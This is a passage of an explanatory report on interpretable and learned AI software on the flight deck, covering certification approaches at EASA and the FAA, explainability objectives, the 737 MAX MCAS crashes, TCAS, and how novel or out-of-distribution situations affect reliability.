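# Interpretable AI on the flight deck and its reliability in novel or ambiguous situations

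## Learned software on the flight deck

Pilots have used automatic controls for more than a century, and almost all of that equipment, including the autopilots on today's airliners, follows rules that engineers wrote. Newer, learned software gets its behaviour from data instead. Developers fit a mathematical model to examples and install the finished model in the aircraft. Such software can detect other aircraft in camera images, suggest a cruising altitude or, so far only in research, move the control surfaces.

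Learned software contains no list of rules that would show why it produced an output, so engineers, pilots and accident investigators need another way to understand it. One way is to use a more interpretable model, meaning one whose steps from input to output are easier for a person to follow by inspecting the model itself. Reliability is also a difficulty, because developers have their best evidence about inputs that resemble the examples the software learned from. The situations in which a crew most needs help, such as a double failure or contradictory instruments, tend to resemble those examples least.

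### Conventional automation

An autopilot holds the aircraft to a target that the crew or another computer has chosen. For altitude, the software subtracts the measured altitude from the selected one, multiplies the difference by a number that engineers fixed in advance, and commands the result as a rate of climb, within limits. If that number were 5 per minute (an invented figure), the software would command an aircraft 200 feet low to climb at 1,000 feet per minute and one 20 feet low to climb at 100, so the climb slows as the aircraft nears its target. A faster control loop moves the elevator until the aircraft climbs at the commanded rate.

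The flight management system is one level above the autopilot. It stores the route, a database of waypoints and procedures, and tables of the aircraft's performance. It uses these and the navigation sensors to calculate the aircraft's position, the path it should follow and the fuel that path will take, and then sends targets to the autopilot. The software is large, but people specified every calculation in it.

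Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that before regulators approve airborne software, developers must connect its behaviour to documented requirements and show by test that it meets each one. Suppose the autopilot must disconnect when the pilot presses a certain button. An auditor can trace that requirement through the design to the code that disconnects the autopilot, and then to the test that runs that code. The auditor can also trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves, and a line that serves no requirement should not be there. Engineers then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. Code that no test has run indicates a missing test or an unwanted function.

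### A network that finds runways

Learned systems on the flight deck are usually neural networks. Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based aids for pilots, has built networks for narrow image-analysis tasks, such as determining whether there is a suitable runway below for landing (TechRadar, *Daedalean*).

To a computer the image is a long list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each of which computes

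h = φ(Wx + b)

where x is the list coming in, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and φ is some simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The result h becomes the input to the next layer. The last layer might give the positions of the runway's four corners in the image.

At first the weights are random and the answers are useless. Training fixes that. Developers collect images on which they have already marked the corners, run each one through the network, and measure how far the answer lies from the marks. They then nudge every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeat this over the whole collection many times. Writing θ for all the weights and offsets together, f for the network, xᵢ for an image and yᵢ for its marked corners, training looks for the θ that makes the average error

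(1/N) Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible over the N images. Nothing in this procedure mentions paint, tarmac or centrelines. If the network comes to rely on the painted numbers at the runway's end, that is because relying on them lowered the average. It may equally have come to rely on the mown grass alongside.

The N images are a sample from a range of conditions, such as certain airports, weather and times of day, each with its own frequency. That range, with its frequencies, is the training distribution. Each condition counts towards the average in proportion to its frequency, so if one image in ten thousand shows a runway under snow, the network can fail on snow almost completely and the average will barely move. An ordinary network also outputs four corners for any image, whether it shows a snow-covered runway, a motorway or a cat. Engineers call an input "out of distribution"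 if it is unlike the training data, whether or not the network gets it right.

Such software can be repeatable without being predictable. The working group page of EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for the systems now before regulators. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US pilots' association, quotes Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, as saying that engineers do all the training on the ground, the weights stay fixed in flight, and the same input always gives the same output. The article concludes that the system is always predictable. This is an overstatement, because an engineer who replays an image will get the same output again but cannot know from this what the output will be for an image nobody has tried.

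### What is in service in late 2026

Perception is the most advanced use of learned software on the flight deck. Daedalean developed PilotEye with the US avionics maker Avidyne. Three cameras, one facing forward and one on each side, feed a neural network that detects other aircraft, gliders, birds and parachutes and alerts the pilot. PilotEye supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment, which mostly depends on the other aircraft broadcasting its position. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have been examining it in parallel.

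PilotEye's approval has been delayed repeatedly. In July 2022, Avidyne was aiming for approval the next year (AIN, 2022). Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave the expected date as early 2025, and by June 2025 AIN (2025) was reporting a target of the end of that year. According to AOPA, the system had passed two of four audits, with the third due to start in summer 2025, and as of October 2025 no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Neither the company nor the agencies appear to have announced an approval since, though this is not evidence that approval was refused. Gouverneur told Scerri at the 2025 Paris air show that Daedalean had developed a certification method with both agencies, but this did not amount to certification. The drone maker Destinus completed its purchase of Daedalean in January 2026, and Aerospace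 Testing International reported that the civil work would continue while defence applications sped up.

Software that advises pilots has advanced further in certification paperwork. Collins Aerospace, a US avionics manufacturer, built a function called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needed much more computation. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how Collins submitted the network's design, training data, test results and operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions under which a learned component is specified to work. The FAA then agreed in writing what evidence would satisfy it. Cofer works for Collins, so this is partly the company's own account. It ends with the agreement and does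 not report that any airline flies with the function.

FOR-DEC AI, a more ambitious adviser from the Spanish firm Kairós Aeroespacial, is at the demonstration stage. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists it among ten finalists from 50 submissions in a competition that EASA held in September. Kairós promises that the crew can trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot still decides. Ryan does not specify whether the underlying model is learned or runs on written rules.

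Learned control is still at the research stage in civil airliners. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that AI in commercial aviation had advanced no further than decision support. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, describes great potential in autonomous flight control and collision avoidance, but uncertainty about how to certify either with confidence. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are at a similar or earlier stage in the cockpit. EASA held a research session on them at its September conference, and its first proposed rules do not cover them.

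### One failure in a billion hours

For large aeroplanes, regulators ask that any single failure condition that would cause a catastrophe, roughly the loss of the aircraft with most of the people aboard, be extremely improbable. By convention that means no more than about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The number comes from rough arithmetic. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. If an aeroplane has around a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, each may use up a hundredth of that tenth:

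10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

Regulators still adjust the framework around the number. The FAA's *N 8110.120* refers to an August 2024 rule that standardised safety assessment criteria across systems on transport aeroplanes.

No one can show a failure rate this low through test flights alone. If failures arrive at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To rule out a rate above 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 0.05, which takes about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

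Engineers can show that hardware meets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour by multiplying the failure rates of independent channels. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method doesn't work for identical copies of software, because they contain the same mistakes. Regulators therefore assign no failure rate to software and instead ask for careful work in proportion to the harm an error could cause. They grade software by design assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where an error has no effect on safety. Most of this work consists of traceability and coverage, which substitute for an impractical number of test hours but don't prove a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

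Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how learned software undermines traditional design assurance. Much of the intended behaviour is specified by the training data, so there are fewer written requirements to trace from. Humans can't interpret the weights, so there is little to trace to. Coverage no longer distinguishes good tests from bad ones, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, and a single test case can score 100%. Developers also train the network on powerful ground computers and then convert it for a small airborne one, which can change its outputs. Ordinary code largely avoids this hazard. The FAA's position in *Technical Discipline* is that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

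EASA's replacement is learning assurance, its term for evidence that a model's data, training and testing justify trust in its behaviour. In a paper that Aviation Today (2021) quoted, the agency wrote that the hard part is guaranteeing that training on sampled data carries over to new operational data.

Regulators have put off the billion-hour question for now. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications with no learned component at level A or B. PilotEye's makers are aiming for level C, and the Collins altitude adviser is at level D. Keeping learned software away from functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft is a sensible place to start, but it relies on the pilot. The altitude adviser was assigned its low level because it only makes recommendations and a pilot is always there to judge them. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of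 Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust such outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

### Where the rules stand

EASA classifies applications by how they divide work between person and machine. At Level 1, the system assists a person in gathering information, analysing it or making decisions. At Level 2, human-AI teaming, the system itself makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, with little or no human intervention in real time. The September paper adds a Level 0 for information processing with no link to decisions. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, which grade the harm an error could do, so a traffic alert is Level 1 whether its failure would be trivial or serious.

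EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, and EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a repost of the agency's notice by Avionics and Testing Innovations, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models that learn from data with or without labelled answers. Generative AI, which includes language models, is to come later, as is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

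Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal on 10 September as awaiting the agency's responses. According to the notice, EASA also planned a second proposal for 2026, to carry the general framework into the rules for particular parts of aviation, but it had not published this by September. Applicants do not have to wait for either proposal because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA can already handle a project through special conditions, which are requirements it writes for one case.

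Guidance on AI is ahead of the rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The second issue, published in March 2024, covered Levels 1 and 2. The draft "completes the technical scope" of EASA's roadmap (EASA, 2026) by covering reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (software that reasons over explicit facts and rules, and so is not learned in the sense used here) and Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. EASA calls the document a "vector of exploration", and including Level 3 in a draft concept paper is far from approving it for flight. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) notes that EASA's roadmap puts fully autonomous airliners at around 2050.

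The FAA gives no dates and has not written general rules for learned software. It works project by project through issue papers, the documents in which it and an applicant settle how an unusual design will meet existing regulations. The Collins agreement came about this way. The FAA sets out its policy in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants to begin with low-risk functions, use existing methods wherever they suffice, and hold designers accountable without speaking of AI as if it were a person. It also distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed once installed, from learning systems, which keep changing in operation, and it will approve the fixed kind first. Congress may change the issue-paper process. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026) describes a bill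 on electric air taxis and similar aircraft that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving issue papers. The bill passed a Senate committee on 22 July 2026 and is not specifically about AI.

The two agencies also differ over what counts as proof. EASA relies heavily on a disciplined development process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA prefers to measure the finished model's precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, as well as how completely the data cover the valid inputs. It defines a model's intended behaviour as its output inside the ODD and its unintended behaviour as its output outside. This distinction assumes that somebody can tell in flight whether the aircraft is inside the ODD.

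A joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is supposed to bring the approaches together. Its first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies drafting it, gave a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's page gave 31 December 2026. The standard did not appear to have been published by early October.

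## What engineers, pilots and investigators each need to understand

Suppose a machine-learning adviser like the Collins one recommends that a crew descend from 37,000 feet to 33,000. An engineer testing the model before approval wants to know whether it behaves sensibly throughout its ODD, for instance whether the altitude it recommends always falls as the aircraft gets heavier, and can spend months finding out. A pilot wants to know whether to accept this one recommendation and may have a minute to decide. A message that the headwind is 40 knots weaker at 33,000 feet would probably be enough. If the aircraft later landed low on fuel, an investigator would want to know what data the software received on that flight and what it displayed, and might find that somebody had typed in the wrong weight.

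### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency means making available what a particular person needs to understand a system, so the same software can be transparent to its engineers but opaque to its pilots.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from input to output by inspecting the model itself. Imagine that the altitude adviser estimates the fuel burned per mile at each altitude as

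fuel = a + b × weight + c × headwind

and recommends the altitude with the lowest result. An engineer can read the cost of each extra knot of headwind straight from c. A network with 10,000 weights might make a better estimate, but no single weight in it would mean anything on its own. The formula is therefore more interpretable than the network.

Explainability is the capacity to give a particular person a usable account of why the software produced an output. A system can be interpretable without being explainable, or the reverse. An engineer can easily read the values of a, b and c, but a pilot with a minute to decide can do little with them. Conversely, designers could pair the network with a display that compares the wind and the predicted fuel at the two altitudes, which the pilot could use even though nobody can follow the weights.

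Definitions of "explainability" and "interpretability" vary. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) use "explainability" for how a system makes a decision and "interpretability" for why, which nearly swaps the two meanings. EASA uses "explainability" for both, and defines it as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The second issue of EASA's concept paper contains this definition and 19 numbered objectives on explainability, which are guidance and not binding requirements.

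### What EASA asks for engineers and certifiers

The first objectives concern everyone except the end user. The applicant lists the people who need explanations, along with their roles and expertise, and states what each group needs. At a minimum, explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help find bias that remains after training, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour. Meeting these needs makes up for some of what engineers lose when they can no longer trace a line of code to a requirement.

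The applicant must also document its methods. EASA separates explanations of the model as a whole from explanations of a single output. For a runway detector, an engineer might explain the model by looking for the kinds of image that most strongly activate one part of the network, and explain a single output by mapping the pixels that mattered in one photograph. Engineers need both kinds of explanation, because a sensible map for one photograph does not guarantee a sensible one for the next.

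EASA admits that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model such as a neural network transparent enough. It still treats learning assurance as a prerequisite and calls explainability "impractical" without it. This order seems right, because a clear explanation of why a detector reported a runway is of little help if nobody knows how often it reports runways that are not there.

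Four further objectives cover checks made while the system is running. The system should give its confidence in each output and monitor whether its inputs are inside the ODD, its outputs are within their performance limits and its confidence is high enough. Engineers can use the results to find weak areas of the model, pilots can use them as warnings, and investigators can retrieve them later, since EASA wants them recorded.

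### What EASA asks for pilots

How much explanation a pilot should get depends on what the software does. EASA's Level 1A covers software that adds to what the pilot perceives without changing how the pilot works, and its example is an enhanced traffic display. At this level, EASA asks for no explanation beyond what existing flight-deck design rules require. PilotEye appears to be Level 1A. At Level 1B, the pilot needs an explanation to judge what the software proposes, and EASA's example is an assistant that proposes the best diversion airport. Explanations are still needed at Level 2 and in the part of Level 3 where a person can override the system, and they stop being needed only when there is no end user.

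For EASA, a relevant explanation is one the pilot must be able to use to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests that it include the goal of the action, the weight given to each factor, the trade-offs between cost and risk, and the sources of the data. The sources can matter because two pilots looking at weather from different sources may disagree about a diversion without either having made a mistake.

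Under other objectives, EASA wants explanations to be concise when time is short, because long ones take up attention, and fuller on request. The crew should also be told beforehand about any action that will affect how they fly the aircraft. EASA gives the example of software that lowers the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance and could startle a crew that did not expect it. In time-critical situations, however, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation. Pilots then have to rely on what EASA calls latent explainability, which is knowledge from training that lets them work out for themselves what the software is doing.

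EASA says the level of detail in an explanation should take account of how much the pilot trusts the system, because a pilot who trusts it may accept less. This guidance could backfire. Pilots who trust a system too much are the most likely to miss its mistakes, and trimming explanations to match trust would give them less information.

Objective 17 requires the applicant to ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA describes ways to comply with most of the neighbouring objectives, but not with this one. It is probably the hardest of the 19 to meet, because the applicant must show that the explanation gives the real reason for the output.

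### What investigators need from the recorder

EASA groups investigators with engineers, as people who want a detailed view of the system's inner workings, but their questions differ. An investigator starts from one flight and has only the data that survived it, so EASA asks for recordings that let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication or cooperation between the crew and the system broke down. Identifying such a breakdown may require recordings of the crew's voices or images of their actions. An airborne system needs crashworthy memory that holds its data for long periods without power, and tools that convert the data into a form people can analyse.

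If a model's weights stay fixed in flight and its inputs are fully recorded, an investigator can replay the flight through the same model. The investigator can then change one input at a time to see what would have altered the result, which is impossible with a pilot's memory.

Recording everything a camera produces may be impractical. A common type of flight data recorder stores 1,024 twelve-bit values per second, or about 1.5 kilobytes, so 25 hours of flight fill roughly 140 megabytes. A camera producing ten colour images per second, each with eight million pixels at three bytes per pixel, would generate 240 megabytes in a single second. Compression would reduce the volume, but the usual kinds discard detail, and a network might respond differently to the compressed image. The designers would have to give the network the same compressed images that are recorded, or show that the difference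 is harmless.

### MCAS: readable software that pilots did not know about

The software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes was conventional, with no learned component. The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward. When the nose is high, they generate extra lift that makes it too easy to pull the nose higher still. Boeing wrote the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle was high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS rotated the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

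One MCAS activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds. Pressing the trim switches, which move the stabiliser by electric motor, stopped MCAS. It could start again five seconds after the pilot released them if the measured angle of attack was still high. MCAS used only one of the two angle-of-attack vanes at a time.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee describes how MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the crew trimmed it back up, more than twenty times, before they lost control and the aircraft hit the Java Sea. All 189 people aboard died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, and the committee listed the missing guidance among the contributing factors.

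Pilots had the least information about MCAS and the least time to interpret it. An engineer with the code could have predicted what MCAS would do with a false reading, and investigators could reconstruct what happened because the flight data recorder distinguished automatic trim commands from the pilots' own. Certifiers had less information than either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

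Boeing had assumed that pilots wouldn't need to know about MCAS because they would recognise its effect as a runaway stabiliser. They had memorised a procedure for that fault, which ends with switching off the electric trim. But in a typical runaway the stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS paused whenever the pilot trimmed and then resumed. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of how crews would respond had not included those other warnings.

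A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before, with the same fault and an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim, moved the stabiliser by hand and reached Jakarta. The captain reported that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, was running the wrong way. He had corrected the aircraft's behaviour without knowing its cause. His report did not direct the mechanics to the faulty vane, and the aircraft took off again the next morning.

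By the time of the second crash, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 switched off the electric trim within about three minutes of take-off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS, while US investigators said their report gave too little attention to how the crew managed speed and trim. On either view, knowing what MCAS was did not give the crew enough time or physical control to save the aircraft.

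A rule that all flight-deck software must be interpretable would not have stopped MCAS, which was already about as interpretable as software can be. EASA's objectives for pilots address the problem more directly. If they had applied to MCAS, Boeing would have had to tell pilots in training what the system did, and in flight when it was about to move the stabiliser. But EASA wrote those objectives for machine learning, which MCAS did not use.

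### The argument against opaque systems

Critics of opaque learned systems on the flight deck can put their case in three premises:

1. The crew must be able to correct any system that could endanger the aircraft.
2. To correct a system, the crew must know why it acted.
3. An opaque model gives no account of why it acted.

It follows that no opaque model should have a function that could endanger the aircraft.

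Aviation already makes exceptions to the first premise. On a modern jet engine, a computer has full authority over the fuel flow, and the pilot can move the thrust lever or shut the engine down but can't meter the fuel by hand. Regulators accept this because engineers developed the software to the highest assurance level. Learned software cannot yet reach that level under EASA's approach, so the premise holds for learned systems for now, but only because the evidence for them is weak.

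The second premise is too strong. The crew on the day before the Lion Air crash did not know why the stabiliser was moving, but they knew that it should not be and which switches would stop it. That was enough to save the flight, although the cause still mattered to the mechanics, who had to find the fault.

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) is a more direct counterexample, since pilots train to obey it without asking for reasons. TCAS is conventional software that interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses their distance and closing speed to estimate the time left until they are closest. If that time falls below about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues a command to climb or descend, or to limit the climb or descent. Two airliners that meet head-on at 450 knots each get a nautical mile closer every four seconds, so designers allow the pilot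 about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre.

When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate, so one crew receives a command to climb and the other a command to descend. A crew that overrules its command on its own reasoning may fly into the other aircraft's path. This happened over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002. A controller told the crew of a Russian Tupolev to descend moments before their TCAS commanded a climb, and they followed the controller. The crew of a DHL Boeing 757 followed their own TCAS command to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

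Pilots can obey TCAS safely because it performs one narrow task, engineers know its logic and have tested it in a very large number of simulated encounters, and an unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm. Pilots also learn in training what the system does and which warnings take priority over it. In EASA's terms, they have latent explainability, even though TCAS gives no reason with its command. A learned system that recommends a diversion has few of these advantages. There are many possible answers, a bad one can have serious consequences, and the crew usually has a few minutes when an explanation could help.

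A better second premise would be that the crew must be able to recognise when a system is acting wrongly and know how to stop it. The system's reasons are often the best way to tell, but for some functions a second instrument, a view out of the window or a clear limit on when to use the system would work as well.

A common objection to the third premise is that engineers can generate explanations for an opaque model after the fact. A second program examines the model, or varies its inputs, and reports which inputs mattered most. But the report can be plausible without identifying the real cause. Suppose a runway detector relies on the mown grass beside the tarmac, and an explanation program highlights the edge where the two meet. A pilot would see the outline of a runway and be reassured, although the detector would fail on a runway surrounded by sand.

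An engineer can check such an explanation by experiment. If the model relies on feature A and not feature B, removing A from the image should change the output and removing B should not. This takes many trials, and an edited image may be so unlike the training data that the result is hard to interpret. The third premise is therefore weaker for engineers and investigators, who have time to check an explanation, than for a pilot on final approach, who must rely on the displayed explanation without testing it.

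### The pilots' federations and the case for testing

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), takes a position close to the three-premise argument. It calls "black box" systems, whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control or in maintenance. It says that AI should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome", and should show how it selected the options and how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose, start any action, and be able to override any automation that receives the AI's output.

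The federations argue that pilots need a matching degree of control and understanding as long as they answer for the outcome of a decision. Sharing decisions with software could also make liability unclear, and might tempt people to choose the option that protects them legally over the safest one. ECA and IFALPA also worry that in unfamiliar situations at the edge of its ODD, a system may stop responding or offer an invented solution without any sign that it is invented.

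The federations are also wary of making trust a goal. EASA lists building the end user's trust among the motives for explainability. The federations say that trust should result from transparency, certification and training, and that promoting it as a branding exercise would make systems less safe. They want calibrated trust, meaning reliance in proportion to what a system can do. The federations have an interest here, since they represent people whose jobs more capable automation could change, but their point about trust holds regardless, because an explanation that makes a pilot more confident in bad advice does harm.

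Read literally, the federations' rule about options is too broad. It suits decisions about diversions and cruise altitudes much better than collision warnings. TCAS gives one command, and choosing between three manoeuvres would take seconds that the crew doesn't have. A learned version of TCAS would break the rule even if it performed better than the present one.

The main reply to the federations is that tested performance matters more than explanation. The FAA's preference for measuring the finished model fits this view. Supporters can argue that passengers already depend on human pilots who can't trace the processing in their own brains, and that airlines qualify those pilots by training and checking them. They can add that a test programme covers thousands of outputs while an explanation covers one, and that explanations give pilots a reason to reject good advice as well as bad.

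A simple calculation shows when this reply works. Let p be the probability that the system's advice is wrong, d the probability that an explanation leads the pilot to reject wrong advice, and r the probability that it leads the pilot to reject right advice. Assume that every rejection of wrong advice avoids harm and every rejection of right advice causes it. Compared with a pilot who always obeys, the explanation reduces harm only if

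p × d > (1 − p) × r

Suppose d is 0.8. If the advice is wrong once in a thousand times, r must be below about 0.0008, which means the pilot wrongly rejects good advice less than about once in 1,250 times. Few explanations are likely to meet that standard, so always following the advice is the better policy. If the advice is wrong one time in ten, r can be as high as about 0.09, or one time in eleven, and even a mediocre explanation may help.

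These figures are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how large p is and how well it is known. In conditions that engineers have tested thoroughly, p may be small and well known, and the case for performance is strong. In a situation unlike the tests, p may be much larger, and nobody has measured it. The performance argument is therefore weakest on the flights where a crew would most want advice. An explanation is worth more on those flights if it remains valid, which engineers would also have to test.

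### What pilots and controllers say and do

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann asked four male pilots what they expected from AI assistants, in interviews of about an hour and a half each. Three were test pilots with a background in fighters, and two of these also regularly tested passenger aircraft. The fourth was a former airline pilot. The four averaged 55 years of age and 9,230 flying hours. The researchers transcribed the interviews and grouped the pilots' comments into themes.

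The pilots wanted explanations, especially when the system's advice differed from what they expected. One said he wanted to know why, so that he could either agree or tell the system to do something else. But they raised trustworthiness less often than other reservations. They worried more that an assistant would fail to keep up when a situation became complicated, and would then add work at the busiest time with irrelevant alerts or requests for input. One said that if a research prototype had been a co-pilot, he "basically would throw him out my flight deck".

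The interviews also suggest a form of explanation that takes less effort to follow than text. One pilot said that he doesn't read the hydraulic pressure as a number. He checks that the needle is in the green range, and whether it shows 260 or 280 bar makes no difference to him. Checklists work in a similar way. Each step leads the pilot to expect a certain response from the aircraft, and if that response is missing, the checklist may not fit the problem. A learned adviser could similarly show what it predicts will happen next, so that the pilot notices when the aircraft does something else.

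Four interviews can identify concerns but can't establish how common they are, and none of the four was a serving airline pilot. Interviews are also a poor way to detect over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice that one would have rejected without the system, because people who rely on a system too much are unlikely to know it. When Zhang and colleagues asked about problems in monitoring today's automation, the pilots reported none, and some were irritated by the question. The researchers advise caution about those answers because much research has found that people become complacent about automation.

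Project Bluebird comes closer to observing people at work with such a system, although its subjects are air traffic controllers. It is a partnership between NATS, which runs air traffic control in the UK, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched two software agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, uses optimisation to plan for many aircraft at once. The paper does not describe either as a machine-learning system, so the study concerns explanations of automated decisions in general.

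The display marked the traffic that constrained a selected aircraft. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. Controllers could use the markings to find mistakes. In one case, Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers pointed out that the speed difference was 12 knots, which closes only one nautical mile in five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In this case, the explanation did what EASA asks by letting an expert see that the reasoning was poor.

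More information did not always make an agent easier to understand. Falcon's complete plans had benefits, but the controllers found its behaviour harder to make sense of than Hawk's, and one remarked that "it is a lot to interpret". Controllers also lost confidence in an agent when it repeatedly failed to act as early as a good controller would, even if its behaviour was safe and they understood it. This is a form of calibrated trust, but the controllers were judging professional competence as well as safety.

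Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They do not report how many controllers took part, and they did not measure whether the displays improved anyone's decisions. The controllers were observing and had time to talk, while a pilot with an engine failure has to fly the aircraft as well as judge the advice. The study supports the idea that experts can use explanations to catch errors when they have time, but it provides no estimate of how often they would catch them under pressure.

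An experiment on how explanations affect pilots would need to include wrong advice. Researchers could give one group recommendations alone and another group the same recommendations with explanations, make some of the recommendations wrong, and count how often each group accepts the wrong ones and rejects the right ones. Those counts would supply d and r in the calculation above. If explanations cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 30%, a large effect, researchers would need about 90 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, assuming one decision per pilot. They could use fewer if each pilot flew several scenarios, but pilots who meet one piece of bad advice may become more suspicious of the next.

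Research on AI for aviation safety has concentrated on building models. *Enhancing aviation safety with artificial intelligence* (Yiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 175 studies, all of which had to present a working model, and recommends that future work incorporate explainable AI. In 59 of the studies, the software assessed the human operator, for example by estimating a pilot's workload or fatigue from brain activity or eye movements. EASA's September paper suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For an AI adviser that depends on the pilot to catch its mistakes, a convincing answer would have to include how often pilots caught them in a simulator.

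## What makes a flight situation novel or ambiguous

A simulator trial can cover only the situations that its designers thought of. People tend to call everything else "novel", a word that covers several problems. The aircraft may have left the conditions the software was built for, or the input may be unlike the training data. The model may also be wrong about an ordinary input. Ambiguity is a separate problem, in which the crew or the software lacks information rather than experience. Engineers need to know which problem they have, because the remedy could be to switch the software off, collect more data, improve the model or fit another sensor.

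*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides the set of all images that a runway-finding network could receive. One region contains the images that meet the ODD. Inside it are two smaller regions, one for images that resemble the training data and one for images that the network gets right. These two overlap, but neither contains the other.

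### Outside the ODD

The operational design domain (ODD) describes conditions for the learned component alone. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain that EASA has a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions in which the whole system works. The ODD is more detailed and includes each condition's limits and how often it occurs. Car makers use "ODD" for the whole system, so the abbreviation can mean different things in the two industries.

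For their runway network, Dario and colleagues require clear daylight and a fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a path that descends at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and lies within 4 degrees of the runway's direction. They also limit pitch, roll and yaw, and only one runway may fit this geometry.

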